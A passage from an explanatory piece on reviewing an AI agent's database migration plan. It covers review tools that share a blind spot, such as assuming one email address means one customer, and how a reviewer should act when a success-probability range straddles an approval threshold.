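| Risk calculator | Past error counts are complete | Nobody counted wrong merges in earlier migrations |
| Dry run | Somebody knows what to look for in the result | The record count passes |

Using several tools together helps only if they fail for different reasons. Here they all lack a fact that the sales staff know, which is that five buyers at a small firm use one email address. A tool might help most by listing the agent's assumptions in plain words, including "one email address means one customer", and sending the list to people who deal with customers. Participants in the Microsoft studies valued such lists, and some used them to find errors, but a tool can list only the assumptions it detects.

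The reviewer also has to decide when to use a tool and what to do with the result. Suppose the head of IT should approve the migration only if its chance of success is above 75%, and the calculator gives a range of 27% to 80%. That range includes the threshold, so the result doesn't settle whether she should approve the plan. She could refuse it, pay for a rehearsal, or approve the first 58 steps and keep the old database until the customers' parcels have had time to arrive.
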